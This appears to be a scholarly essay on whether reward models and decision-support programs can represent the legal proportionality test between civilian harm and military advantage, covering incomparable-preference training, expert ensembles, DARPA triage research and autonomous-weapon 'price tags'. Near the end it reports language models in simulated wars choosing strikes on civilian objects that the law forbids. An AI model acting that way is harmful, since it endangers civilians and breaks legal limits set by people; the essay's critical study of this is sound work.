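The three officers in the previous section produced a cycle of majorities that no score could match. Dong and colleagues work through a similar cycle in which each majority is two-thirds. To match one of these majorities, a reward model must score the preferred option higher than the other by log 2, about 0.69. The three score differences around the cycle have to add up to zero, but matching all three majorities would require a total of 2.08. The best fit gives all three options the same score and predicts an even split on every pair, so the scores don't show the two-thirds majority on each pair.

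The same sum is about 2.2 for A+, A and B in the forced-choice example, even though the majority preferences there don't form a cycle. Unranked options can therefore be as hard for a scalar model to fit as a cycle is.

Dong and colleagues cite a result that cycles become almost certain as the number of annotators grows, but this depends on how varied the annotators' preferences are. If experts differed only in their exchange rates, there would be no cycles, because the majority would always side with the expert whose rate is in the middle. Cycles become possible when experts also disagree about something else, such as how to weigh a school against a church. The fit can be wrong even without cycles, as it was with B−.

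A more detailed reward model isn't necessarily more accurate. Dong and colleagues split a reward model's avoidable error into two parts, one from treating different options as the same and the other from disagreements that no single score can reproduce. A model that can't tell a school from a shop makes the first kind of error. Once it can, experts' disagreements about how much more a school matters can cause the second kind. They tested this on simulated judges, ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and judgments of chatbot conversations. As the models drew finer distinctions, the first error fell and the second rose, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. Their proof also covers direct preference optimisation, a method that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, so leaving out the reward model doesn't solve the problem.

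### What optimisation does to an invented margin

The invented gap of 0.58 between A and B is small enough that a person who saw the scores might treat it as a near tie, but optimising a policy on those scores multiplies the odds of the better-scored option, as the first section explained. Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, describe training that repeats this step in rounds, with a penalty for moving away from the previous round's policy rather than the original one.

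Since each round starts where the last one ended, the effect compounds. Suppose a policy begins by recommending A and B equally often, the strength of the penalty, β, is 1, and the scores don't change:

| Rounds | Share of recommendations for B |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 64% |
| 5 | 95% |
| 10 | 99.7% |

A fixed penalty for leaving the original policy would limit this drift, but the trained policy would still favour B. The penalty would also hold back improvements that the experts do want, such as choosing A+ over A, because it applies whether a margin reflects the experts' judgment or only the forced comparison.

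An expert might accept any one of these recommendations, since neither attack is better. But over 100 such decisions, experts who split evenly would choose each attack about 50 times, while the policy would choose B almost every time. The policy's choices would result in about 400 more expected civilian deaths than the experts' choices and 150 more points of military advantage. If the researcher had asked about B+ instead of A+, the policy would choose A almost every time, with about 400 fewer expected deaths than the experts' choices and 150 fewer points of advantage.

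## Reward models that leave some options unranked

To avoid producing a preference between attacks A and B that experts don't hold, a reward model needs training data that record when experts leave a pair unranked, and an output that distinguishes such pairs from ties. A design from July 2026 has both, at least in theory. Other designs replace the single score with a group of models, a distribution of scores, several rewards or a probability for each pair, but most still rank every option when used to choose.

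### Four answers instead of two

Drago and colleagues propose comparison-based reinforcement learning, in which an expert sees two options and says that the first is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they are incomparable, which here means unranked. They assume that the expert judges every option by several utilities, called objectives, and answers "incomparable" when the objectives conflict. For a self-driving car, the objectives might be speed and safety. The developer chooses the number of objectives, and the algorithm learns the utilities from the expert's answers.

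Two objectives are enough for the attacks. Suppose again that an expert accepts every rate from 2 to 5 deaths per point of advantage. Her objectives are then an attack's value at a rate of 2 and its value at a rate of 5. These values are 0 and 6 for A, and −2 and 13 for B. Using "few deaths" and "much advantage" as the objectives instead would bring back Pareto dominance, which can't classify even the attack on the empty truck as excessive.

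Letting experts decline to rank some options may also improve the rest of their answers. Drago and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Costa-Gomes and colleagues, in which people who could put off a choice were more consistent than people who had to make one. But the theory doesn't cover experts who answer "incomparable" because a scenario is unclear, so a developer would have to identify those answers separately, for example with a button for unclear scenarios.

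### From utilities to labels

The multi-objective Bradley–Terry model predicts how likely the expert is to give each label. Take the first option's lead over the second on each objective, counting a deficit as a negative lead. S is the sum of these leads. D is their spread: the square root of the sum of their squared distances from their average. Each label gets a score:

| Label | Score |
|---|---|
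| The first is better | S / 2 |
| The second is better | −S / 2 |
| Equally good | α |
| Unranked | γ × D + β |

P(label) = exp(score of that label) / (sum of exp(score) over all four labels)

The numbers α and β set how readily the expert calls options equal or unranked, and γ sets how strongly she reacts to conflict between the objectives. If there is only one objective and the expert never uses the last two labels, the formula reduces to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

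With two objectives, D is the difference between the two leads divided by √2. Suppose α is 1, β is 0 and γ is 0.7, and all the attacks' values are doubled so that the expert makes few random errors. A then leads B by 4 on one objective and trails by 14 on the other, so S is −10 and D is about 12.7. The four scores are −5, 5, 1 and 8.9, and the probability of "unranked" is 98%.

| Comparison | First better | Second better | Equally good | Unranked |
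|---|---|---|---|---|
| A+ against A | 66% | 1% | 24% | 9% |
| A against B | under 1% | 2% | under 1% | 98% |
| A+ against B | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% | over 99% |
| A against B+ | under 1% | 13% | under 1% | 87% |

No single score could match this pattern. The model can also reproduce verdicts if "refrain" is included as an option with a value of 0 on both objectives. It gives a 98% chance that the expert ranks refraining above C, and a 98% chance that she leaves B and refraining unranked, because B is acceptable at some of her rates and excessive at others.

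The results depend heavily on γ. At γ = 0.5, the model gives a 65% chance that the expert ranks B+ above A, although A is ahead at a rate of 2, because B+ leads by so much at a rate of 5 that the sum outweighs the conflict. Drago and colleagues' formal requirements for a model permit this, since they require "unranked" only when an option's leads and deficits are equally large.

The formula also contains a complete ordering, because the odds of "the first is better" against "the second is better" depend only on S. Anyone who ignores the other two labels can recover this ordering by ranking options by the sum of their utilities. Here it would use a rate of 3.5, the middle of the expert's range, and put attack B above attack A.

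### Why training is harder

The ordinary Bradley–Terry penalty is convex in the gap between two scores, so an algorithm that keeps moving downhill on its curve can't get stuck in the wrong valley. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, no model can keep this property and also meet their requirements. In addition to the requirement for conflicts, they require a preference to be the most likely label when one option is far ahead on every objective, and "equally good" to be the most likely label when the options are level on every objective.

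The difficulty arises even with one unranked pair. Attack A could score higher on the first objective and attack B on the second, or the reverse, and both arrangements fit the label equally well. Halfway between these arrangements, the two attacks are tied on each objective, which fits the label poorly. The penalty therefore has two separate minima, with higher values between them.

The proof considers pairs in which one option leads by x on one objective and trails by x on the other, and assumes that the penalty for every label is convex:

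1. When x is very large in either direction, "unranked" must be the likeliest of the four labels, so its probability settles above 25% at both ends. A convex curve that levels off at both ends is flat, so the probability of "unranked" is the same for every x.
2. When x is 0, "equally good" must be likelier than "unranked". The probability of "unranked" is therefore below 50% everywhere.
3. "Equally good" must be likelier than "unranked" at 0 and less likely at the ends. With a convex penalty, this is possible only if its probability falls to zero at both ends.
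4. At the ends, the two preference labels therefore share more than 50%. Neither can be as likely as "unranked", so each must keep some probability, and by the reasoning of step 1 both are flat as well.
5. If three of the four probabilities never change, the fourth can't change either. But "equally good" has to rise from zero at the ends to first place in the middle, which is a contradiction.

As a result, training may stop at a solution that isn't the best. The error bound for such a solution includes a term that grows with the share of unranked pairs and doesn't shrink with more data. This is a drawback for proportionality, where the unranked pairs are the reason for using the model. Drago and colleagues give a procedure that finds the best solution for two objectives by solving a finite number of convex problems, but whether an efficient procedure exists for three is an open question.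 Losing convexity matters less in practice than it may seem, because most reward models are large neural networks, whose training isn't convex even with the ordinary formula.

### What the labels can reveal

With two objectives, even a perfect fit to unlimited labels determines the utilities only up to their order and one unknown scale. The order doesn't matter. The scale is unknown because γ can't be separated from the distance between the two utilities using the labels alone, so the developer has to choose a value for γ.

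For the attacks, the labels therefore reveal the middle of an expert's range of exchange rates but not its width. An expert with a range of 2 to 5 and a γ of 0.5 would give the same answers, with the same frequencies, as one with a range of about 2.4 to 4.6 and a γ of 0.7. A sensible convention is to set γ just below 0.71. As long as β is 0 and ties are rare, "unranked" is then the most likely label almost exactly when the two utilities disagree. The narrower range fits the earlier result for B+, which is better than A at every rate above 2.33. But a range set this way measures how readily an expert declines to rank, so a cautious expert could get a wide range even if the law permits only a narrow one.

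With three or more objectives, the labels can't identify the individual utilities at all, because the formula uses only their sum and spread, and infinitely many sets of utilities share the same values for both. If an expert is torn both about how to weigh civilian lives against military advantage and about how to weigh a school against a church, the fitted model could still predict which pairs she leaves unranked, but it might not show which conflict is responsible. That matters a lot if lawyers want to inspect or narrow the exchange rates, though it matters little to a developer who only wants predicted labels.

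The evidence so far is mathematical, apart from one simulation. Drago and colleagues used a five-by-five grid in which an agent had up to three objectives: reaching a target in one corner, reaching the top row, and avoiding obstacles. A simulated expert, which followed the multi-objective Bradley–Terry formula exactly, labelled 5,000 pairs of routes in each of ten runs. With the first two objectives, training recovered the reward for the target almost exactly and the reward for the top row up to a constant. With all three, the other two learned rewards included part of the penalty for obstacles, as the theory predicts. Because no humans labelled the routes, the simulation can't show whether officers or lawyers would use "incomparable" in the way the formula assumes. A human test is feasible, since a hundred experts could supply 5,000 comparisons by labelling 50 pairs each.

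### An ensemble that has to be unanimous

Wang suggests using an ensemble of unmodified reward models. Each model gives one number per option but applies a different permissible weighting of the objectives. If all the models put the same option first, the ensemble ranks it first, and if they all score the options equally, the ensemble treats them as equal. Otherwise, it reports a hard choice. This implements Hájek and Rabinowicz's permissible orderings. Two models with exchange rates of 2 and 5 would be enough to represent the attacks example, since both rank A+ above A but they order A and B differently. The proposal is conceptual and untested, and Wang expects the ensemble to be slower and more expensive than a single model.

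Engineers already use groups of reward models, but to measure uncertainty. They train several copies on the same kind of data, with different random starting points, and treat disagreement as a sign that the copies need more examples. Suppose they train ten copies on the forced comparisons of A+, A and B from the previous section. With enough answers, all ten settle on the same compromise and put B about 0.58 points above A, a preference that no expert held. More data can't remove the disagreement in Wang's ensemble, because its models use different exchange rates by design.

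Robust optimisation, a family of methods that protect against the worst case, also considers a range of weights. Wang points out that it assumes one of those weights is correct but unknown. It also gives an answer where the ensemble gives none. A's lowest value between rates of 2 and 5 is 0, and B's is −2, so a worst-case method picks A.

The models should share their estimates of deaths and advantage, so that they can disagree only because their weights differ. If each model makes its own estimates, two of them may disagree about an attack because one predicts 9 deaths and the other 14. The ensemble would then label the attack a hard choice when the planner only needs better surveillance.

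Wang wants the weights to reflect "the range of permissible trade-offs", which leaves open who decides what is permissible. A developer could ask experts for the turning points described earlier and give each expert's exchange rate to one model. But a rate isn't lawful just because an officer holds it, and the range would depend on who took part. The choice of rates is especially important under unanimity because an extra model can remove rankings but never add them. If a developer adds a model with a rate of 0.5 to the pair at 2 and 5, A is no longer acceptable at every rate. With enough extreme models, the ensemble can rank little beyond cases where one option Pareto-dominates another.

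Requiring 95% agreement would stop one extreme model from blocking every ranking, but it can break transitivity, for the same reason that Hájek and Rabinowicz's "almost better" does. It also gives a lawyer with an unusual but correct view of the law no more weight than one who is mistaken. A military legal service or a court could instead set the upper and lower limits of the range directly. It would then have to defend two numbers that states have so far avoided stating, although each would be easier to defend than a single exact rate.

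### One model for each expert

Another way to get different weights is to build a separate model for each expert. The US military research agency DARPA has supported this approach in a programme called In the Moment, which began with medical triage, the task of deciding which casualties to treat first. DARPA (2022) noted that two seasoned military leaders may make different decisions in the same scenario. The programme's manager, Matt Turek, counts a decision as difficult when trusted decision-makers disagree and no correct answer exists (DARPA, 2023). A choice between two attacks that experts can't rank fits that description.

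The researchers describe a decision-maker by attributes. *ALIGN* (2025) lists six for triage, including fairness, risk aversion and "moral desert", and gives the case of a thief who is more seriously injured than the person who tried to stop him. An unadjusted language model treats the thief first because of his injuries, but when set to high moral desert it treats the other person first. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) sets such attributes with written instructions. The instructions for low "protocol focus", for example, allow the model to break a rule if following it would lead to a worse result.

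Kitware, a software company in the programme, developed a more systematic method, described in *Steerable Pluralism* (Adams, Hu and colleagues, 2025). A language model scores every possible response on every attribute from 0 to 1. A person's profile is a list of target values on the same scale, and the system picks the response whose scores are closest to the targets by straight-line distance. Any two distances can be compared, so for every pair of responses, a profile either ranks one above the other or ties them. The system therefore can't report that a person left two responses unranked.

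Choosing the option closest to a target can also favour a more harmful attack over a less harmful one, a problem that a score to be maximised doesn't have. Suppose a developer used expected civilian harm as an attribute and gave a commander who usually accepts moderate harm a target of 0.4. An attack with a harm of 0.4 would then beat an otherwise identical attack with a harm of 0.3, as if B were better than B+. Closeness makes sense for imitating how someone decides, but less harm should always count as better. Adams and colleagues note that their system can use other ways of matching responses to profiles, so a developer could replace the distance rule.

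*Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making* (McVay, de Visser and colleagues) reports results from 64 military medical staff. The researchers measured each person's attributes in triage scenarios, then showed them decisions by AI systems with similar or different attributes. Participants trusted systems that decided as they did more, but the correlation was weak (about 0.23). When they had to delegate to either an AI matched to them or an unadjusted one, they chose the matched one 85% of the time. According to Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026), the second phase of DARPA's programme moves to cybersecurity, and DARPA wants people to delegate 85% of decisions to AI, up from 60% in the first phase. Britain has run triage trials with a similar aim. UK Defence Journal's *AI tested to support battlefield medical decisions* reports that the medics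 learned only afterwards that they had been dealing with AI, and that researchers were still analysing the results.

These findings show that people prefer a system whose priorities match their own. That preference is a poor measure of success for proportionality, because a commander who accepts too much civilian harm would also trust a system that accepts too much. The legal standard is what a reasonable commander would decide, so a system matched to one commander could remove a check on his judgment.

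A collection of profiles is more useful than any single one. In Kitware's method, the language model scores the responses once, and the system can then compare those scores with any number of targets with little extra computation. Adams and colleagues built one benchmark with six moral attributes and seven levels of each, which allows 117,649 profiles. With a better rule than distance, a developer could use the profiles of many experts as the models in Wang's ensemble. The ensemble would show where experts disagree, but not which pairs an individual expert leaves unranked, because each profile has only one target per attribute. If half the experts have a firm rate of 2.2 and the other half a firm rate of 3.5, the ensemble leaves A and B unranked even though no expert does.

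### A distribution of scores

A reward model can also output a range of possible scores for each option, with a probability for each score. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proposed such models to detect unrecorded differences between the people who labeled the training data. Developers can train them on ordinary forced comparisons, so they are much easier to adopt than a method that needs four labels. If the range for an attack is wide, its average score may be misleading.

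But a separate distribution for each attack omits the fact that both values depend on the same exchange rate. Suppose that every exchange rate from 2 to 5 is equally likely. A's value then lies anywhere from 0 to 6, and A+'s value anywhere from 1 to 7. Treating these two distributions as independent gives a 35% chance that A is better than A+. The true chance is zero, because A+ is better by one death at every rate. To avoid this error, the model has to draw one exchange rate and apply it to both attacks, which makes each draw a member of an ensemble like Wang's.

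A wide distribution is also ambiguous, because forced comparisons don't show whether it reflects disagreement, unranked options or poor information about the attack.

### Separate rewards with limits and priorities

Experts who can't rank two attacks overall can usually tell which one would kill fewer civilians, and they can often tell which brings more advantage. A developer could ask these two questions separately and train one reward model on each set of answers. Drago and colleagues describe several methods that collect separate feedback, including Safe RLHF (Dai et al., 2024). In Safe RLHF, people judge which of two chatbot responses is more helpful and, separately, which is less harmful. Training then makes the chatbot as helpful as possible while keeping its average harm below a limit.

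The two resulting scores form a vector reward, which keeps harm separate from advantage. But choosing a policy under a limit on average harm combines them again and restores an exchange rate, which can be calculated. Suppose a policy may cause at most 10 deaths on average and can refrain or choose A or B. It gets the most advantage by choosing B 75% of the time and A 25% of the time. The standard technique for finding this mixture subtracts a fixed amount of advantage for each expected death, and the mixture is optimal only if A and B then score equally. That requires subtracting one point for every 2.67 deaths. If the limit is 3 deaths, the best policy mixes A with refraining, and the rate becomes one point for every 2 deaths. So the exchange rate depends on the limit and on which targets are available, and nobody has judged that either rate is right.

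If the limit instead applies to each attack separately, a ceiling of 10 deaths makes the policy always choose A over B, but the number of deaths doesn't matter at all within the ceiling. The policy would therefore choose an attack with 10 deaths and an advantage of 2.1 over A, which has 4 deaths and an advantage of 2. Such a constraint suits an outright prohibition, such as the ban on deliberately attacking civilians, but the proportionality rule has no fixed ceiling.

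Lexicographic methods avoid an exchange rate by putting the objectives in strict order of priority, so that a lower one only breaks ties. If preventing civilian deaths comes first, the policy refrains from every attack with any expected deaths, and if advantage comes first, it chooses B over A however many people B kills. Developers can soften the order by allowing options that are slightly worse on the first objective, but a tolerance of 10 deaths above the minimum is again a casualty ceiling. Objections about exchange rates therefore don't apply to every way of combining rewards, but all these methods still rank A against B, based on a limit or an order of priority that the developer chose.

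Combining scores from separately trained models has a further problem, because a Bradley–Terry score measures how consistently people choose, not how much is at stake. Suppose 99% of experts agree that A is less harmful than B, and 80% agree that B brings more advantage. A then leads by 4.6 points on the harm score and B leads by 1.4 on the advantage score, so a developer who weights the scores equally and adds them will rank A first. If the experts had been more careless and only 75% had noticed that A is less harmful, A's lead on harm would be 1.1 points and B would rank first, even though the expected deaths from each option would be the same. Before using a range of exchange rates, the developer would have to convert the harm score back into expected deaths and find some equivalent for advantage.

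One way to avoid the conversion is to give the expert a weighting with each pair and ask which option is better under that weighting. Drago and colleagues object that experts would first have to put numbers on their utilities. This method would also leave out the judgment that matters for proportionality, because an expert who knows that a point of advantage is worth 3 deaths and that the two attacks have scores of 2 and 5 only has to do arithmetic.

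### Models that allow cycles

Some methods don't use scores. In Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues published in 2024, the model takes two options and predicts the probability that people prefer one to the other. It can represent the cycle among the three officers, because the three probabilities don't have to come from a single set of scores. Training then searches for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. For a cycle of two-thirds majorities, that policy chooses each option a third of the time.

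A pairwise model also fits the forced choices among A+, A and B better than a scalar one. It can match all three results exactly, so it doesn't add a false gap between A and B. The best policy never chooses A, and any mixture of A+ and B is equally good.

This still doesn't solve the problem, because cycles violate transitivity, whereas unranked options violate completeness. The model gives every pair a preference probability, and a probability of 50% is as ambiguous as an even split among experts. Applying the small-improvement test to the model's predictions can rule out equality, but it can't distinguish experts who leave the options unranked from experts who apply firm but different rates. Experts' small habits can also become firm choices in the policy. If 55% of experts pick B over both A and A+, perhaps because B comes first on the form, the policy that no other policy beats always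 chooses B, unless a penalty keeps it close to the original model.

A pairwise model could output probabilities for all four labels instead of one preference probability. Wang accepts that, with enough good labels, a system could in principle learn to reproduce people's responses to hard choices. A four-label model would not need utilities, and its designers would not have to decide how many objectives there are. But without the consistency that utilities provide, it could predict that A+ is better than A and A is better than C, yet leave A+ and C unranked.

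## Attempts to compute proportionality

Researchers have built or designed several programs that produce verdicts on proportionality, most of them simpler than the reward models in the previous section. In every case, people determine how civilian harm is weighed against military advantage. Some developers write the verdicts in advance or fit weights to experts' choices. Others leave the weighting unspecified or ask a commander to set a limit.

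### Learning an answer key

*Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations Based on SARSA and PPO Models* (Maathuis, 2026) describes every attack by four features: the severity of civilian injuries, the severity of civilian deaths, the size of the military advantage, and whether the attack damages civilian objects. The first three have three grades each and the last is yes or no, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 54 possible attacks. The program classifies each attack as "proportional" or "disproportional". It gains 10 points if its answer matches a rule fixed beforehand and loses 10 if it doesn't.

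Maathuis trained two reinforcement-learning algorithms this way, SARSA and PPO. Maathuis, in *Genetic Algorithms for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations*, tried a third method on 54 attacks of the same kind, and Maathuis and Scharringa, in *Hybrid AI Model for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations*, combined a neural network with hand-written rules. Each method had one version that counted only physical harm and another that also counted psychological harm:

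| Method | Accuracy, physical harm only | Accuracy, psychological harm included |
|---|---|---|
| SARSA | about 44% | about 41% |
| PPO | 100% | 100% |
| Genetic algorithm | 100% | 96% |
| Neural network with rules | 72% | 64% |

A score of 100% shows that the program reproduced the rule. It is no evidence that the rule is right, because the answers were marked against that same rule. If every attack had counted as proportional under the rule, a program could have scored 100% by approving all of them.

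PPO was also tested only on attacks it had trained on. It kept separate settings for each of the 54 attacks, so training on one did not affect its answer for another, and a list of the 54 correct answers would have worked equally well. Maathuis acknowledges that overfitting is possible and suggests adding more variables and data.

SARSA's scores are below the 50% that random guessing would average, which is evidence of a problem with the training, not of anything about proportionality. After each answer, SARSA adjusts its estimate using the points it just earned plus 90% of its estimate for the next attack. The attacks come up at random, so the estimate for the next one is unrelated to whether the last answer was right and only adds noise. Maathuis's version of PPO ignores the next attack, which probably explains part of the difference in scores.

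The genetic algorithm starts with 50 to 100 random lists of 54 answers. It favours the better lists, recombines them and makes occasional random changes. A list gets one point for every answer that matches the expert rules, so the program uses the answer key at every step. It found a perfect list for physical harm after about 120 generations, but its best list for the version with psychological harm still had two errors after 250 generations. Maathuis attributes this to more complex rules. However, each correct answer adds one point whatever the other 53 are, so complex rules shouldn't make the search harder. The two errors may remain because the program stopped too early.

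The model by Maathuis and Scharringa does some of the weighing before it applies its rules, when it grades quantities such as deaths as "medium" or "high". One rule classes an attack as highly disproportional if injuries are low, deaths are high, civilian objects suffer damage and the military advantage is very low. The model uses fuzzy logic, in which a number can belong partly to two grades. For example, eight deaths might count as 70% "medium" and 30% "high". Training adjusts where the grades overlap, and moving the boundary of "high" can change a verdict even if the rules stay the same.

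The verdict also depends on what a model counts. In simulations for *System Dynamics Model for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations*, including psychological harm lowered the share of "proportional" verdicts by 7 percentage points.

### Weights fitted to experts' choices

Reed, Petty and colleagues (2016), in *A principles-based model of ethical considerations in military decision making*, took the weights from experts. They surveyed 51 people with military expertise, 35 with expertise in the humanities and 55 non-experts about six scenarios. Each scenario offered two actions that violated different principles. The four principles were sparing civilians, military necessity, proportionality, and having a reasonable prospect of success. (By "proportionality" the researchers meant not causing far more damage than the enemy's aggression had caused, which differs from the legal rule.)

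In one scenario, enemy troops have occupied a border village. A ground assault would cause about 700 civilian and 65 military casualties. An air strike on an enemy base would cause 5,000 military casualties and no civilian ones. Participants could say that one action was clearly or somewhat ethically preferable, or that neither was.

The model gives each principle a weight, adds up the weights of the principles that an action violates, and recommends the action with the smaller total. The weights that best matched the experts' answers were 1.00 for sparing civilians, 0.65 for necessity, 0.25 for proportionality and 0 for prospect of success. The model therefore recommends the air strike. It would do the same if the ground assault endangered 7 civilians instead of 700, because for these scenarios the researchers entered only which principle each action violates.

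Only the order of the weights matters here, because each scenario sets just two principles against each other. Weights of 1.00, 0.02, 0.01 and 0 would produce the same six recommendations. The six comparisons therefore can't determine exchange rates between principles, though the fitted numbers look like them.

The experts could decline to prefer either action. The fitted model returns "neither" only if the two totals are equal, which never happens in these scenarios because no two of the fitted weights are equal. The survey also didn't distinguish experts who found the actions equally good from experts who couldn't rank them.

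Reed and colleagues found that their model agreed with the experts more often than the experts agreed with one another. A model can do this by always giving the most popular answer, without having better judgment than the experts. If 50% of experts prefer one action, 30% prefer the other, and 20% prefer neither, such a model agrees with 50% of them, while two experts picked at random agree only 38% of the time. In the survey, the experts disagreed with one another more often than they agreed, and the researchers tested the model on the same scenarios they had used to fit it.

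### A formula with the rate left blank

Tomasz Zurek, Taylor Woodcock, Magdalena Pacholska and Tom van Engers proposed a model that weighs incidental harm directly against military advantage (Asser Institute, *New Working Paper on Computational Modelling of the Proportionality Analysis under IHL*, 2022). Zurek, Kwik and van Engers then designed a whole targeting system around such a comparison in *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law* (2023).

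Their system would predict the possible results of each attack and score every result on two values, civilian welfare and military advantage. The scores could come from formulas or from a model trained on numbers that human annotators assign. For each value, the system would multiply each result's score by the result's probability and add up the products to get an expected score. Up to this point the reward is a vector, because the two scores stay separate.

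The proportionality test then compares the scores using a coefficient, p, which sets the ratio at which harm becomes excessive. Zurek and colleagues do not give p a value. They think the main difficulty is scoring harm and advantage, not balancing them, but balancing is easy only once somebody has chosen p. For the invented attack B, moving the limit from 2.2 to 2.5 deaths per point reverses the verdict.

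Keeping p separate makes the design easy to improve. A developer could run the test at both ends of a range, such as 2 and 5, and flag any attack that passes at only one end. This would fit the researchers' description of preferences as "partial orderings", which can leave some options unranked.

Another part of the design does rank A against B. To minimise civilian harm, the system selects the attack with the highest ratio of advantage to harm. A brings 0.5 points of advantage per expected death and B about 0.42, so the system selects A. But the result depends on where the advantage scale starts. If the scorers had started it one point higher, A's advantage would fall from 2 to 1 and B's from 5 to 4. The system would then select B, which would bring about 0.33 points per death to A's 0.25. The difference between the attacks is three points on either scale, so a comparison that uses only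 differences would not change. Before using the ratio, the scorers would have to agree on what counts as no advantage.

### Price tags set by commanders

In *AWS compliance with the ethical principle of proportionality*, Zając (2023) proposes that commanders make the proportionality judgment before they send out an autonomous weapon, one that can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Every few days, they would decide how many civilian lives are worth sacrificing to destroy a generic target, such as a tank in one sector of the front. The weapon would estimate the harm from each possible strike and attack only if the estimate stayed within this "price tag". Unlike a general casualty ceiling, a price tag would depend on the type of target, the place and the time.

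The legal scholar Marcus Wagner objects that nobody can determine in advance what destroying a radar installation will be worth at a particular moment. Zając agrees that this is impossible outside the context of a particular war or battle, but thinks a commander can often do it a few hours ahead. Artillery shells and torpedoes also take time to arrive, so the people who fire them already have to judge the advantage of a strike before it lands.

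Another lawyer, Louise Doswald-Beck, holds that one can't say a factory is worth a certain number of civilians. Zając agrees that one can't give a precise number, such as 241. But he thinks reasonable people would agree that killing 100 civilians to destroy a tank is excessive in nearly all circumstances, and that killing one usually isn't.

This reply supports only a range of possible limits, but the weapon must be set to a single number. If the limit is 4, it attacks at 4 expected deaths and holds back at 5. Zając himself calls a comparable answer "a marker of insanity", namely that making seven families homeless to save one life is acceptable but eight is too many.

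Zając takes a stricter standard from Haque, under which combatants should refrain from any attack that isn't clearly proportionate. A commander who thinks the limit for a tank is between 2 and 12 deaths would set the weapon's maximum at 2. The weapon would then carry out no strikes in the disputed range, and nobody would have to find the exact limit. The cutoff at 2 would still be sharp, and the army would give up some lawful attacks, but mistakes about the limit would mostly favour civilians.

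The price tag reflects only the advantage that destroying a target of that type nearly always brings. If a tank is blocking the main road for an offensive, the weapon doesn't count the extra advantage and is more cautious than a person might be. If the tank has broken down and its crew has left, the weapon may accept civilian deaths for almost no military advantage. Zając replies that people make this mistake too, and that commanders would have to allow for it when they set the price tag.

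Zając prefers such direct instructions to machine learning. He doubts that lawyers and ethicists could supply enough correctly solved cases to train a machine, and the small number of court decisions makes this problem worse.

### Counting civilians is a separate task

A price tag protects civilians only if the weapon has a good estimate of how many are at risk. Zając regards predicting an explosion's effects as a physics problem, and notes that even sceptics of autonomous weapons think software can handle it. It is harder to predict who will be inside a building when the weapon strikes.

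*The New York Times* reported in December 2024 that the Israeli military often estimated civilian harm in Gaza using a statistical model based mainly on mobile-phone use in the wider neighbourhood, rather than extensive surveillance of the particular building. As with any collateral damage estimate, someone still has to weigh the result against the military advantage.

An estimate of how many civilians remain can be correct for a neighbourhood but badly wrong for each building in it. Suppose that ten buildings each had 20 residents before the war, and that phone use suggests 80% of the people have left. The estimate is then 4 civilians per building, but eight buildings are actually empty and nobody has left the other two. If officers accept up to 5 deaths per target, they would approve all ten strikes, and 40 people could die. If they had surveillance of each building, they could apply the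 same limit, approve only the eight strikes on empty buildings, and avoid all 40 deaths without changing their exchange rate.

Estimation software can also influence the weighing through what it leaves out. If it reports expected deaths but not mental injury or the loss of a water supply, an officer in a hurry may weigh only the deaths.

### Language models in simulated wars

A general-purpose language model can choose targets without an explicit formula. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested three such models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1, in 90 simulated crises set in three regions. The models acted as agents in the conflict and chose actions over many turns.

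All three models chose some strikes on civilian objects, which the law forbids however large the military advantage. Llama 3.1 averaged 3.47 of these strikes per simulation and Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90. Drinkall also measured tolerance for civilian harm with a simulated casualty value based on military doctrine. The average value rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

The strikes on civilian objects are clearer evidence of a problem than the rise in tolerated harm, which is harder to interpret because the casualty value measures harm but not military advantage. A commander with a fixed exchange rate between the two would also accept 68% more harm if the advantage grew by 68%. As the crises went on, the models may have accepted more civilian deaths for the same advantage, or they may have rated later targets as more important.

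Developers have since released much stronger models, so these figures don't describe current ones. Drinkall concludes more generally that choosing a model for military use also means choosing how much legal and moral risk to accept. That conclusion still applies if newer models differ from one another as much as these three did.

To find the exchange rate that a model's choices imply, a researcher would have to keep the target and the circumstances fixed and change only the expected deaths. Suppose the model approves an attack with an advantage score of 5 until the expected deaths exceed 10. Its implied rate is then 2 deaths per point. If putting the advantage first in the question raises the limit to 20 deaths, the implied rate becomes 4, and the difference is an effect of wording. Even a rate that stays the same across wordings might only reflect a test that forces the model to answer "attack"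 or "refrain".

### What a recommendation does to the commander

Some legal scholars object to any program that recommends a verdict, even if a commander makes the final decision. They argue that the law requires a person to reason about the particular attack. A learned model bases its verdict on an attack's resemblance to past cases, so the verdict may depend on a legally irrelevant feature. For example, if most approved strikes in its training data happened at night, it might approve night strikes more readily. The commander sees the recommendation but not the pattern behind it, and may accept it without weighing harm against advantage.

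The cadets who changed their answers on an adviser's recommendation show that this worry is realistic. But they followed human advisers about as readily as robot advisers, so a staff lawyer's recommendation might have a similar effect. A program may still do more damage if many commanders use it, because they would all receive the same mistaken advice.

*Technologies of Decision Support and Proportionality in International Humanitarian Law* traces the problem to proportionality itself. It argues that proportionality has grown from a limited space for discretion within particular rules into a "master norm" that encourages compromise throughout the law of war. It also argues that both proportionality and AI support rest on cost-benefit analysis and encourage armies to turn the world into data. This conflicts with the first objection, which treats computation as foreign to how commanders are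 supposed to reason. If proportionality already works like a cost-benefit analysis, removing the computer would not remove the reliance on that kind of reasoning.

Supporters of explicit models can reply that the models' weights are open to inspection. Zurek and colleagues expect that commanders could not explain in detail how much weight they gave to each additional adjutant killed or waiter injured. A lawyer who thinks a coefficient p is too high can object before the attack, but nobody can look up the rate a commander has in mind. Supporters can add that software has no wish to see a strike go ahead. Zając imagines a pilot who, perhaps unconsciously, adjusts his estimate of the damage to keep it within the limit.

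The reply is strong for a formula with one coefficient, but weaker for a neural network, whose exchange rate isn't written down anywhere. Researchers can still estimate that rate by testing the network on thousands of invented attacks, far more than they could reasonably ask a commander to judge, but the tests wouldn't show whether the law permits it. A commander, however, can give reasons under questioning and bears legal responsibility for the attack. Zurek and colleagues accept that the commander keeps this responsibility however much the system does.

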